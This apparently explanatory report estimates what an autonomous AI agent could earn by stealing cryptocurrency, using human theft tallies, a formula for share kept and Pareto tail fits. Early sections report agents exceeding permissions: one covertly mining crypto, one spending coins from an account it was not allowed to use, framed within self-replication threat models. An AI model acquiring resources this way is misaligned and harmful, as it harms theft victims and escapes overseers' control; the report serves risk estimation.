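# Human Cryptocurrency Theft as a Guide to What AI Agents Could Earn

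## Using human thefts to estimate what an AI agent could earn

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running code, using websites and making payments with little human direction between steps. Some AI safety researchers ask whether such an agent could keep itself running without human support. It would have to pay for computing, and one way to get the money is to steal it. If an agent could exploit computer systems as well as human thieves do, how much money would it get?

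There is little experience with AI agents to base an estimate on. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on actual harm directly linked to AI systems was scarce. But there is a long record of cryptocurrency theft by humans, including the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. An estimate can start from that record. It then has to account for how much of the headline amount a thief can actually spend, and for whether AI agents are similar enough to human thieves for the result to apply to them.

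### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of research on self-replication, the ability of an AI system to set up running copies of itself. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) grouped acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the team warned that its tests could not rule out much better results from near-future models.

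In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* split replication into four capabilities: getting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing itself on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping its machines when people try to regain control. The Institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks in closed environments. With ten tries at each task, the best model had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions and computing providers' websites well, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They never passed a simulation of the kind of identity check that banks run. The Institute expected newer image generators to change that soon, and the models tested are well over a year old, so the failure is weak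 evidence about an agent of late 2026. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still tracks simplified replication tasks.

*RepliBench* tests whether a model can obtain resources, but passing doesn't show how much it could obtain. An agent that can open a wallet and send a payment may still have no money to put in it.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, go further than the test designers and argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability. They reason that an agent can swap coins for goods and services so easily that acquiring coins is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general. They also collect cases of agents that already handle coins. One, Terminal of Truths, promoted a token in its own wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Researchers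 at Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. In June 2026, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, an OpenAI model in training spent test coins with no market value from an account it had no permission to use. None of these cases was a theft that paid for anything, and Marino and Juels's argument assumes that coins are easy to spend, which is uncertain for stolen coins that investigators are watching.

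### Why cryptocurrency is the usual test case

An agent without a human sponsor would find it hard to get an ordinary bank account. In the United States, Know Your Customer rules require financial institutions to identify their customers, and a bank or a government can halt a payment or freeze an account. Cryptocurrency works without such institutions. Transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each store in full and update by agreement. To hold coins, a person or program needs an address, which works like an account number but doesn't require a name. According to the first version of the paper by Marino and Juels, the only prerequisite for an address is a pair of linked numbers, the public key and the private key.

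Cryptocurrency transfers are also ordinarily final. Once the computers of a blockchain have agreed on a transaction, nobody can ordinarily erase it, whereas banks can often reverse a mistaken payment. A thief who moves coins to his own address is therefore more likely to keep them than someone who diverts a bank transfer is to keep the money.

Finally, the ledger is public, so anyone can see the amounts and addresses, add up what was stolen and often follow where the coins go next. Few other kinds of theft leave such a record. Investigators call funds traceable when they know which addresses now hold them, but that does not make the funds recoverable, because moving the coins still takes the private key.

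Marino and Juels wrote in the 2025 version of their paper that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen". In the 2026 revision they write that accounts "generally cannot be frozen", and they list exceptions. The exchanges and cash machines that convert coins into ordinary money can check identities and refuse customers, some tokens have a freezing function in their code, and the Ethereum network has undone transactions at least once. Marino and Juels think that thieves and agents can often get around such controls, but they concede that the exceptions make the harms they describe milder. Records of human thefts can show how much milder, because human thieves have faced the same controls.

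A private key is the secret number that authorizes spending from an address, so whoever learns it can empty the address. Exchanges, the companies where customers trade coins, need to keep some keys on internet-connected computers to pay out withdrawals quickly. A store of coins whose keys are online is called a hot wallet, and one whose keys stay offline is called a cold wallet.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts instead of companies. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), these contracts hold billions of dollars of users' money, and an attack on a flaw in one often causes an instant and irreversible loss. A thief can either obtain a private key, mostly by deceiving or hacking the people and companies that guard it, or find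 a mistake in contract code that anyone may call.

Stablecoins are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Their issuers can often freeze them, so a thief who takes stablecoins has reason to exchange them fast. A thief can also use a bridge, which moves value from one blockchain to another, or a mixer, which pools many users' coins to obscure which belong to whom. On Bitcoin, mixing is done through a coinjoin, a single transaction that combines payments from several people.

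### Estimating from past cases

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who forecast a plan's outcome by thinking through the plan itself tend to underestimate its costs and overestimate its benefits. They recommended looking at how similar plans had turned out. The past cases a forecaster uses are called the reference class.

An Edinburgh tram project shows how past cases can improve an estimate and still leave it far too low. In 2004, planners estimated that a second line would cost £320 million, including £64 million for surprises. The engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland compared the plan with overruns on earlier projects and concluded that the city needed to set aside £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line opened in 2014, three years late, for £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices. Arup had anticipated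 this, because the record measured overruns from the decision to build, and the tram project had not yet reached that stage, which left more time for things to go wrong.

The same habit affects estimates of what an AI agent could steal, when a forecaster assumes that an agent able to find the flaw in a contract holding $10 million would earn $10 million. Real thefts include the difficulties this assumption leaves out, such as an issuer freezing the tokens or a buyer paying only half their value, whether or not the forecaster thought of them.

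One way a reference class can mislead is by being a biased sample. Records of theft mostly cover successful attempts that somebody noticed. Suppose thieves make 50 attempts, of which one brings in $1 million and the other 49 bring in nothing. The average recorded theft is $1 million, but the average attempt is worth $20,000. Multiplying the recorded average by the number of attempts an agent might make would overestimate its earnings by a factor of 50.

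AI agents may differ from the human thieves on record. Those thieves include lone programmers, criminal groups and state-backed teams, so the estimate depends on which group one picks, and an AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It may work faster and in more places at once than any person, but it may have no human accomplice with a passport. It also makes mistakes that few human thieves would make. Marino and Juels mention one agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that lost $100,000 to an attacker who slipped it a command.

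### The formula

The estimate comes down to one line:

expected earnings = attempts × chance of success × gross take × share kept − costs

The gross take is the market value of the stolen assets at the time of the theft, which is the figure reported in the news. The share kept is the fraction of that value the thief can eventually spend. Costs cover every attempt, including failed ones. The net proceeds of a single successful theft are the gross take times the share kept, minus the cost of carrying out that theft.

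The share kept has three parts of its own:

share kept = (1 − fraction frozen or returned) × (1 − conversion loss) × (1 − cash-out fee)

Issuers and exchanges freeze some of the money, and some thieves return part of it. Conversion loss is the value lost when the thief exchanges what he stole for something easier to use, for instance because selling a large amount of an obscure token lowers its price. The cash-out fee is what a middleman charges to turn coins into ordinary money. The parts multiply because each applies to what the previous one left.

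In an invented example, a thief steals $1 million and 20% of it gets frozen. Conversion costs 10% of the rest, and a middleman charges 15% of what is left after that. The thief keeps 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 61%, which is $612,000. If he makes 100 attempts with a 2% chance of success each, he can expect two successes and $1,224,000. If each attempt costs $2,000, he is left with about $1 million, half of the $2 million that headlines would report.

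With a 2% chance of stealing $612,000, an attempt is worth $12,240 on average, so theft is profitable as long as each attempt costs less than that. If the chance of success fell to one in a thousand, an attempt would still be worth $612. A human specialist would be unlikely to spend weeks on an attempt at those odds. An agent that could make an attempt for a few dollars of computing might try, as long as enough of the limited supply of targets remained.

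Because the formula multiplies four terms, errors compound. If each term is twice its true value, the product is sixteen times too high. Multiplying averages is also reliable only when the terms are independent. Suppose one thief steals $10 million and keeps 20% of it, and another steals $1 million and keeps 80%. The average theft is $5.5 million and the average share kept is 50%, which suggests the thieves keep $2.75 million per theft. They actually keep $2 million and $0.8 million, an average of $1.4 million. If larger thefts draw a stronger response that reduces the share thieves keep, the formula overstates earnings in the same way.

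Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management group, use a similar formula to estimate the damage that AI-assisted attacks might do. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. To account for uncertainty, they ask experts for a range for each term, then run simulations that draw repeatedly from those ranges to produce a spread of outcomes. They also estimate a baseline for attackers with little or no AI before adding any effect of AI, and the record of human theft can serve as that baseline here. Their last term measures the victim's loss, so estimating a thief's income also requires multiplying by the share of the loss that the thief keeps.

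Researchers already use records of human thefts to test how well agents find and exploit flaws. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on DeFi services across nine blockchains and records the attacker's profit for each. Agents work on an isolated copy of the blockchain as it stood at a particular moment in its history, and their grade depends on the economic impact of their attack. This is a fair test of that skill, but on an isolated copy no issuer freezes the tokens afterwards and no middleman takes a cut, so a good score is better evidence of the gross take than of earnings. Descriptions of some of these attacks may also have been in a model's training data.

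How far to adjust the human baseline for AI depends on the term. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher probability that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after larger and better defended victims. These correspond to the chance of success, the attempts and the gross take, but none of them changes the share kept. An agent ten times better than a human at breaking in would still face the same issuers and middlemen, perhaps on worse terms if it had to find a human to deal with them. It might avoid the last fee, though, if it could buy computing from someone who accepts coins.

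## How stolen cryptocurrency is counted

The formula's figure for gross take usually comes from a private company. Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell software for tracing payments across blockchains, CertiK and PeckShield sell security services, and all four publish tallies of stolen cryptocurrency. DefiLlama, a public data site, keeps its own list. Totals for 2025 range from $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion, and much of the difference is due to whether firms count thefts from ordinary people's wallets.

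### Building a total

A blockchain records a stolen payment the same way it records an honest one, because the thief used a valid key or called a function that the contract allowed. The record doesn't show whether the owner agreed, so analysts learn of a theft when an exchange announces a breach, a customer complains, or someone notices a wallet emptying in a way that resembles earlier thefts. In a December 2025 analysis that Asia Times republished, Chainalysis estimated thefts from personal wallets using patterns on the ledger and reports from victims and companies. It called the result a lower bound.

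The analyst then lists the addresses that received the coins and adds up what arrived, counting each coin only once. If a thief passes $1 million through five addresses, the transfers total $5 million, but the theft is still only $1 million. For this reason, the estimate of criminal income in TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) leaves out later laundering.

Chainalysis values each theft in dollars at the time it happened. Even for a closely studied theft like Bybit, estimates differ. TRM gives $1.46 billion, Chainalysis $1.5 billion, and Fortune (2025) $1.4 billion. Rounding probably explains much of the difference, which matters little for an estimate this rough.

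The definition of theft can change the total a great deal. TRM estimates that people sent about $35 billion to fraud schemes in 2025, but it excludes that money from its theft total because the victims made the payments themselves. Counting a tenth of it as theft would more than double the total. Phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into giving up a key or approving a payment, is a borderline case. CertiK includes it, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026).

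Firms also have to decide whether to count money that wasn't cryptocurrency when the thief took it. PeckShield counted $268.8 million in losses for November 2026, and Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses* attributes about $133 million of that to an attack on the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. The attackers moved ordinary money out of the bank's own account, and the bank said they may have converted it into cryptocurrency afterwards. TRM excludes crimes that begin in ordinary money, so its rule would remove about half of PeckShield's total. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) gives CertiK's total for the month as $268.2 million, almost the same as PeckShield's, but the two firms may have counted different thefts.

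### The 2025 totals

The table gives four counts for 2025. The CertiK and DefiLlama figures come from Frances's *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, and the exact Chainalysis figure comes from The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025* (2025). "Services" here means exchanges, bridges, DeFi projects and similar businesses.

| Who counted | Total for 2025 | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
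| Chainalysis | $3.41 billion | Services and personal wallets, January to early December |
| CertiK | $3.35 billion | Attacks and probably phishing, as in its 2026 tallies |
| TRM Labs | $2.87 billion | Services and large, confirmed thefts from personal wallets |
| DefiLlama | $2.72 billion | Its public list of hacks |

Chainalysis attributes $713 million of its total to personal wallets. Subtracting that leaves about $2.70 billion, which is within $20 million of DefiLlama's figure and about 6% below TRM's. TRM's figure may be higher because it covered the whole year and included the largest personal thefts. The three counts are therefore fairly close on how much thieves took from businesses.

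Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, with at least 80,000 victims, up from 54,000 thefts and 40,000 victims in 2022. The average theft cost the victim about $4,500. Chainalysis thinks the true number is far higher. It added the ability to track these thefts only in mid-2025 (Mariblock, 2025), so totals it published before then are not comparable with later ones.

A small part of this category involves violence. Chainalysis put completed thefts by force at $58 million in 2025, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). The total roughly triples, to about $180 million, when it includes ransom demands, blocked transfers and money that was later frozen or recovered.

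Including thefts from personal wallets also changes the trend. Chainalysis's total, which includes them, barely moved between 2024 and 2025, from $3.38 billion to $3.41 billion. DefiLlama's rose by more than half, from $1.7 billion to $2.7 billion, according to figures from the investment firm ARK Invest cited in CryptoPotato's *Crypto Has Lost 57 Cents to Hackers for Every Dollar Earned* (2026). In Chainalysis's total, a fall in personal wallet thefts from $1.5 billion to $713 million nearly offset the growth in thefts from businesses.

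Estimates of what one theft earns can differ by a factor of about 900 depending on how thefts are counted. TRM's average for 2025 is $19.5 million per incident. Dividing Chainalysis's total by its 158,000 personal wallet incidents gives about $22,000, and adding the few hundred attacks on businesses to the count would hardly change that. Both are valid averages of recorded thefts. Counts like TRM's are the right ones for forecasting what an agent could take from exchanges. For an agent that tricks individuals one at a time, the $4,500 figure is a better starting point.

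### The 2026 totals

*H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (TRM Labs, 2026) reports 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, the most TRM has recorded in any six months. It puts losses at $972 million, less than half the $2.3 billion lost in the first half of 2025.

Other firms counted the same six months differently. Blockaid, a security company, found $1.1 billion stolen in 212 incidents, according to Unchained (2026). Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT* gives $1.32 billion in 224 incidents. Quill Audits counted only DeFi hacks and found $935.3 million stolen in 87 incidents, as reported in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Its dollar total is close to TRM's with fewer than half as many incidents, because small thefts add many incidents but little money. Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws, published the same numbers as TRM, 207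 incidents and $972 million. Two firms working separately would be unlikely to match that closely, so they probably share data and shouldn't count as two confirmations.

One theft seems to explain most of Global Ledger's higher total. Global Ledger's three largest cases, KelpDAO, Drift Protocol and "Trezor Value Wallet", total $846 million. TRM values the first two at $577 million, which leaves about $269 million for the third. Trezor is a brand of device that keeps keys offline, so the victim was probably a private holder. Blockaid's four largest incidents are KelpDAO, Drift, Resolv and CowSwap, which total about $707 million, so it evidently left the Trezor case out. TRM probably did too, because adding $269 million to Blockaid's four would bring five thefts to $976 million, more than TRM counted for all 207. TRM counts large personal thefts when it can confirm them, so its decision on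 this one may have depended on the available evidence.

DefiLlama counted $2.24 billion stolen in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.48 billion in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure includes $387 million taken from the exchange Bitget on September 24. On October 29, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance. By October 31, DefiLlama's total for the year was $8.74 billion and CertiK's was $9.2 billion. Adding CertiK's November figure to its total gives about $9.5 billion for the first eleven months.

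### North Korea's share

Analysts attribute most of the money stolen from businesses in 2025 and 2026 to hackers working for North Korea. Chainalysis attributed at least $2.02 billion to North Korea in 2025, which is 76% of what thieves took from services, or 59% of its full total when personal wallets are included. TRM attributed $1.92 billion, or 67% of its own total. The three percentages describe roughly the same thefts, divided by different totals.

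TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, dated October 30, estimates that North Korea had stolen $7.4 billion so far in 2026, or 85% of the value of all hacks that year to date. This implies a worldwide total of about $8.7 billion, close to DefiLlama's total.

The cumulative totals are harder to reconcile. Chainalysis counts at least $6.75 billion stolen through the end of 2025. TRM counts $12.8 billion across 100 incidents since 2017, but subtracting the 2026 thefts leaves $5.4 billion, about $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis's figure. CertiK also gives $6.75 billion, but across 263 incidents from 2016 to early 2026. It may have taken the figure from Chainalysis, since the two match exactly despite covering different periods. The Record reported that the United Nations was tracking about $3 billion in thefts over five years.

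Mixing these series causes errors. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* puts Chainalysis's figures for earlier years next to TRM's for 2026. Adding Chainalysis's $6.75 billion to TRM's $7.4 billion gives more than $14 billion, which neither firm's method produces. Press summaries can also get the dates wrong. The Record wrote that Chainalysis's $6.75 billion covered thefts since 2022, but the annual figures in Finance.ua for 2022 to 2025 add up to only about $5.6 billion, so the total must include earlier thefts.

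### How investigators decide who did it

Investigators have to infer who controls an address. They look at whether stolen coins end up at addresses already linked to an earlier theft, how the thieves got in, and how the money moves afterwards. Chainalysis found that North Korean groups send just over 60% of their money in transfers below $500,000, whereas other thieves send most of theirs in transfers of $1 million or more. It also found that North Korean groups rely much more heavily on Chinese-language laundering services. Governments may add unpublished intelligence.

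Fortune reported that the FBI quickly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft. Attribution of the Binance theft was at least as fast. TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for a strand of North Korean hacking, in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*, dated October 29, the day of the theft. The FBI and Chainalysis reached the same conclusion. According to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026), Binance had not then published the root cause of the breach. Such early attributions presumably rest more on where the money went and on resemblance to older cases than on a finished investigation.

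A similar laundering pattern is reasonable evidence that North Korea committed a theft. But if analysts rely partly on that pattern, they could wrongly attribute a theft to North Korea because another thief used the same services in the same way. That theft would then become part of the pattern used to judge later ones. Agreement among the FBI, TRM and Chainalysis reduces this risk somewhat, but less than if they were fully independent, because they examine the same ledger and share information.

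North Korea denies all the thefts attributed to it. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of leader Kim Jong Un, called the FBI's accusation over Binance absurd and a political provocation by the United States. The government routinely rejects such accusations and would have reason to do so even if it were responsible, so the denial is weak evidence about who took the money. A rebuttal of the tracing itself would be stronger evidence.

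A forecaster may want to leave state-backed thieves out of the reference class for an unsponsored AI agent. Excluding the thefts TRM attributes to North Korea leaves about $0.95 billion of its 2025 total and about $1.3 billion of its implied 2026 total. If TRM has wrongly attributed even one very large theft to North Korea, the amount stolen by thieves without state backing would be much larger.

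### Reliability of the totals

Some thefts are never listed. CertiK thinks that smaller North Korean attacks have probably gone unreported, and Chainalysis warns that its known cases may be only the most visible part of the country's activity. Other thefts are added late. TRM first counted just over $2.1 billion for the first half of 2025 (Fadilpašić, 2025, *H1 2025 ‘Marks a Pivotal Shift in Crypto Hacking’*) and now gives $2.3 billion. The $972 million for the first half of 2026 may rise in the same way. Since a company can hide a small loss more easily than a huge one, the missing thefts are probably small on average. Leaving them out makes the total a little too low and the average theft, which the formula uses, too high.

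Prices can change a lot before a thief spends anything. Most of the Bybit loot was ether, the main currency of the Ethereum network, and Frances calculated that ether fell 26.7% in the month after the theft. If thieves had held $1.46 billion entirely in ether for that month, they would have had less than $1.1 billion left. Bitcoin's price change in the month after the largest recent hacks ranged from a fall of 15.5% to a rise of 19.9%. Totals that span several years add together thefts valued at very different prices, so part of any rise in them may come from higher coin prices rather than more successful theft.

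Most headline figures also include money that the thief later lost. DefiLlama's list of the year's largest hacks includes $320 million taken from the Liquid Network in September 2026, although money was later returned. CertiK publishes totals both with and without such money. For October 2026, it recorded about $6.5 billion in losses, of which $3.03 billion was frozen or returned, leaving $3.47 billion. The formula already subtracts this money through the share kept, so a forecaster who applied that share to the lower figure would subtract it twice.

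The theft totals show little sign of being inflated, although most of these firms sell protection against the thefts they count, and large numbers help to sell tracing software and security audits. DefiLlama doesn't sell tracing, and its 2025 figure almost equals Chainalysis's without personal wallets. TRM's estimate of North Korea's earlier thefts is lower than Chainalysis's, though TRM attributes part of the 2025 rise in recorded crime to better detection through its own alert system, the Beacon Network. Outsiders can also check the amounts on the public ledger. It is harder for them to check who controlled an address, because much of that evidence stays inside the firms and government agencies, so the split between North Korea and everyone else is less certain than the amounts.

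## How a few thefts dominate the totals

The formula requires a gross take for a single theft. Dividing a year's total by the number of thefts gives an average, but for cryptocurrency that average depends mostly on a handful of cases. The Bybit theft alone made up about 44% of the $3.41 billion that Chainalysis counted for 2025, according to The Block, and the three largest hacks made up 69% of what thieves took from services.

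Frances lists the three largest hacks of 2025 as Bybit and the DeFi services Cetus ($223 million) and Balancer ($128 million). With Bybit at $1.5 billion, they total $1.85 billion. That is 69% of the $2.70 billion that services lost, but only 54% of the full $3.41 billion, which also includes thefts from personal wallets.

Chainalysis also compared the largest theft with the median, the one in the middle of a list sorted by size. Asia Times reported that in 2025 the largest was more than 1,000 times the median for the first time. According to CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025*, this gap was wider than during the price boom of 2021. The largest theft, from Bybit, was about $1.5 billion, so the median must have been below about $1.5 million. TRM's average for the same year was $19.5 million, at least 13 times the median.

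A few thefts dominate the totals even without Bybit, which is an extreme case. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) covers 218 incidents from 2022 to early 2026, worth $7.76 billion in all. The eight largest account for 50.6% of the money and the twenty largest for 71.4%. If Bybit is excluded, the next seven account for 39% of the remaining money.

### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

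A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. Adding the Bybit theft to a list of a thousand ordinary thefts greatly raises the average loss, whereas adding the world's tallest person to a crowd of a thousand barely changes the average height.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The left side is the probability that a theft exceeds x dollars. The smallest theft the model covers is m, and the tail exponent α sets how quickly large thefts become rare. Suppose m is $100,000. If α is 1, one theft in ten exceeds $1 million, one in a hundred exceeds $10 million and one in a thousand exceeds $100 million. If α is 2, only one in a million exceeds $100 million.

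The mean depends on whether the rarity of large thefts makes up for their size. When α is 1, thefts between $1 million and $10 million are a tenth as common as thefts between $100,000 and $1 million but ten times as large, so each group adds about $230,000 to the mean. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. When α is below 1, each larger group adds more than the one before it. When α is above 1, each adds less, and the mean is finite, at αm/(α − 1). The median is m × 2^(1/α), which is finite for any α.

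The table shows what this does when the smallest theft is $100,000.

| α | Median theft | Mean theft | Share of the money in the largest 1% of thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141,000 | $200,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | 22% |
| 1.2 | $178,000 | $600,000 | 46% |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | 66% |
| 1.05 | $194,000 | $2.1 million | 80% |
| 0.9 | $216,000 | Infinite | Not defined |

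Lowering α from 1.2 to 1.05 raises the median by 9% and more than triples the mean. A small error in α therefore causes a large error in a forecast of the mean but only a small one in a forecast of the median.

Averaging the recorded thefts instead of fitting a curve has the same problem. If α is 1 or less, the average never settles, because a longer record is likely to include a larger theft than any before it. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost per data breach. They concluded that the running total grows faster than in proportion to time, and by their formula, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7.

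If α is between 1 and 2, the average settles as data accumulates, but slowly. For a quantity like height, four times as much data halves the typical error in the average. When α is 4/3, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. A forecaster with 300 thefts would need nearly 5,000 to halve the error, and by the time that many had occurred, both the thieves and their targets would have changed.

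A thief can't take more than the victim holds, so the true mean theft is finite. When α is near or below 1, though, the mean depends mainly on how much the richest targets hold.

### Published estimates of the tail

*Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) has the most detailed published fit. It combined seven public lists of DeFi losses, removed duplicates and kept 1,075 events between February 2020 and May 2026. The mean loss was $8.79 million and the median was $0.50 million. The largest loss was $624 million, from the Ronin bridge in 2022.

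Bundi then divided the events into seven sectors and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible relative of the formula above, to the largest losses in each. The results correspond to an α between about 1.3 and 1.6 for lending, trading, yield products and stablecoins, which means a finite mean, and about 0.7 for derivatives and 0.5 for bridges, which means an infinite one. Bundi cites a study of operational losses at banks whose results correspond to an α between about 0.7 and 1.2, so the four main DeFi sectors are no more prone to extreme losses than banks are.

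These estimates are very uncertain because each is based on only 20 to 51 large losses. Bundi's 95% interval for bridges corresponds to an α from about 0.3 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite or infinite. Dropping the largest lending loss raises the lending estimate from about 1.3 to 2.9. A lognormal distribution, which is also skewed but always has a finite mean, fits the large losses about as well.

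In Bundi's simulations, the total loss that bridges would exceed in only one year out of a thousand is about a third of all the money they hold, provided that no theft can exceed the holdings of the largest bridge. Without that limit, the loss is 673 times all the money they hold, which is impossible.

The data imperfectly match the thefts an agent might commit. Bundi excludes exchanges, leaving out Bybit and Binance, so the tail of all cryptocurrency theft may be heavier than these figures suggest. About $1.2 billion of the $9.45 billion total comes from fraud by insiders, often a project's own operators stealing deposits. Like the firms' tallies, Bundi's list misses some small incidents.

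*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports an α of about 1.33 for 601 exploits, and finds that fewer than 50 of them account for about 80% of the losses. This exponent deserves less weight than Bundi's. Elem and Talmon treat a very small p-value on a goodness-of-fit test as support for the Pareto shape, but a small p-value on that test normally counts against the fit. Their two findings also don't agree closely. In a pure Pareto distribution with an α of 1.33, the largest 50 of 601 thefts would hold about 54% of the money, and a share of 80% would require an α of about 1.1. The 80% figure is more reliable than the exponent because it comes directly from the incidents.

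Together, these studies suggest that α is probably between 1 and 1.6 for most kinds of DeFi theft, and possibly lower for bridges. Over most of that range, the mean is a poor guide to what a single thief will get.

### The 2026 average before and after Binance

TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) counted about $1.73 billion stolen in 333 incidents by early September, an average of $5.2 million per incident. Mascellino's *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (2026) put the Bitget theft at $387.5 million. Adding that theft raises the average to $6.3 million, and also adding the $6.36 billion from Binance raises it to about $25 million.

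This calculation leaves out every other theft after early September. Most were probably small, so including them would lower the average a little. DefiLlama's figures, which Frances gives through the end of October, include them and produce similar averages of about $27 million per incident ($8.74 billion in 325 incidents), or about $7.3 million without Binance.

A few enormous thefts hardly change the median. In a list of 333 thefts sorted by size, the median is the 167th. If two enormous thefts are added, the median becomes the 168th, which is probably almost the same size. For the first half of 2026, TRM's median was $219,000, according to COINTURK's *2026'nın ilk yarısında kripto para saldırıları 207 vakayla rekor kırdı* (2026). The average for the same 207 incidents was $4.7 million, about 21 times as much.

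A single theft can also reverse a trend in the average. In the first ten months of 2025, DefiLlama listed 120 incidents worth $2.51 billion, an average of about $21 million. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 average was about a third of that, and a forecaster could reasonably have said that thefts were getting smaller. With it, the average was higher than in 2025, even though most thieves' hauls were the same in both calculations.

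Errors in valuing the largest theft also affect the totals more than omitting small thefts does. According to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), Chainalysis estimated the Binance theft at $5.912 billion. That is about $450 million less than TRM's estimate, a difference larger than the whole Bitget theft and about equal to 2,000 thefts of TRM's median size. Early outside estimates of the Bitget theft were $170 million to $183 million, less than half the company's final figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea named as primary suspect in $387 million Bitget crypto hack* (2026).

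The median also has a weakness because it depends on how many small thefts the list includes. Adding Chainalysis's 158,000 personal wallet thefts to a list of a few hundred attacks on businesses would lower the median to a few thousand dollars at most.

### State-backed thieves and everyone else

The average also depends on who the thieves are. CertiK attributes 79 of the 2025 incidents to North Korea. These were 12% of the thefts but accounted for 61% of the money, about $2.06 billion, and they averaged about $26 million each. Everyone else took about $1.34 billion in 577 incidents, an average of about $2.3 million. (The two amounts add up to $3.40 billion, slightly more than the $3.35 billion Frances gives as CertiK's total.)

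Other years look similar. According to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), Chainalysis attributed 47 thefts totaling $1.34 billion in 2024 to North Korea. They averaged about $29 million each. TRM attributed $643 million of the $972 million stolen in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, which leaves $329 million for other thieves. TRM doesn't attribute every small theft, but if North Korea committed only a few of the 207 thefts, the others averaged between $1.6 million and $1.8 million.

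A few large thefts account for most of North Korea's average. Its 78 incidents other than Bybit average about $7 million in CertiK's data. Drift and KelpDAO account for $577 million of the $643 million stolen in the first half of 2026. A typical North Korean theft is therefore much smaller than the $26 million average, though probably still larger than a typical theft by someone else.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of target. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, thefts from centralized exchanges average $95 million and thefts from bridges $109 million, compared with $15 million for lending services. Exchanges and bridges account for about 60% of the losses but 21% of the incidents. Groups that can break into them steal much more, whether or not they are better at breaking into other targets.

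The split may also exaggerate the difference. Investigators put more work into large thefts, so they are more likely to identify the thief. Small North Korean thefts that nobody attributes fall into the other group, which lowers that group's average and raises North Korea's. Moving 50 thefts of $200,000 each to North Korea's group would add only $10 million to its total but reduce its average from $26 million to $16 million.

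For an agent without state support, $2.3 million is a better starting point than $26 million, because most of the thieves behind the lower figure also worked without it. But that figure is a mean, and a few large thefts probably raise it well above what most of those thieves got. If the Cetus and Balancer thefts are among the 577, those two account for about a quarter of the money.

### Choosing between the median, the mean and the maximum

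The median is the best guide to what one successful theft brings in. It was $219,000 for TRM's incidents in the first half of 2026, before any freezing of funds or cash-out fees.

Multiplying the mean by the number of successful thefts gives the expected total, which is the right estimate for the combined earnings of many agents over a long time but can be far off for one agent. Suppose an agent committed ten of the 207 thefts in TRM's first-half data, chosen at random. Multiplying the mean by ten gives $47 million. But there is about a 90% chance that the ten would include neither Drift nor KelpDAO. The other 205 thefts average only $1.9 million, so an agent that missed both could expect about $19 million. Most such agents would get less than that, because the remaining thefts also vary widely in size.

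Multiplying the median by ten gives $2.2 million, which is probably too low because ten thefts are likely to include at least one much larger than the median. A forecaster estimating what one agent would earn from several successful thefts would do better to draw repeatedly from the list of past thefts and look at the spread of totals.

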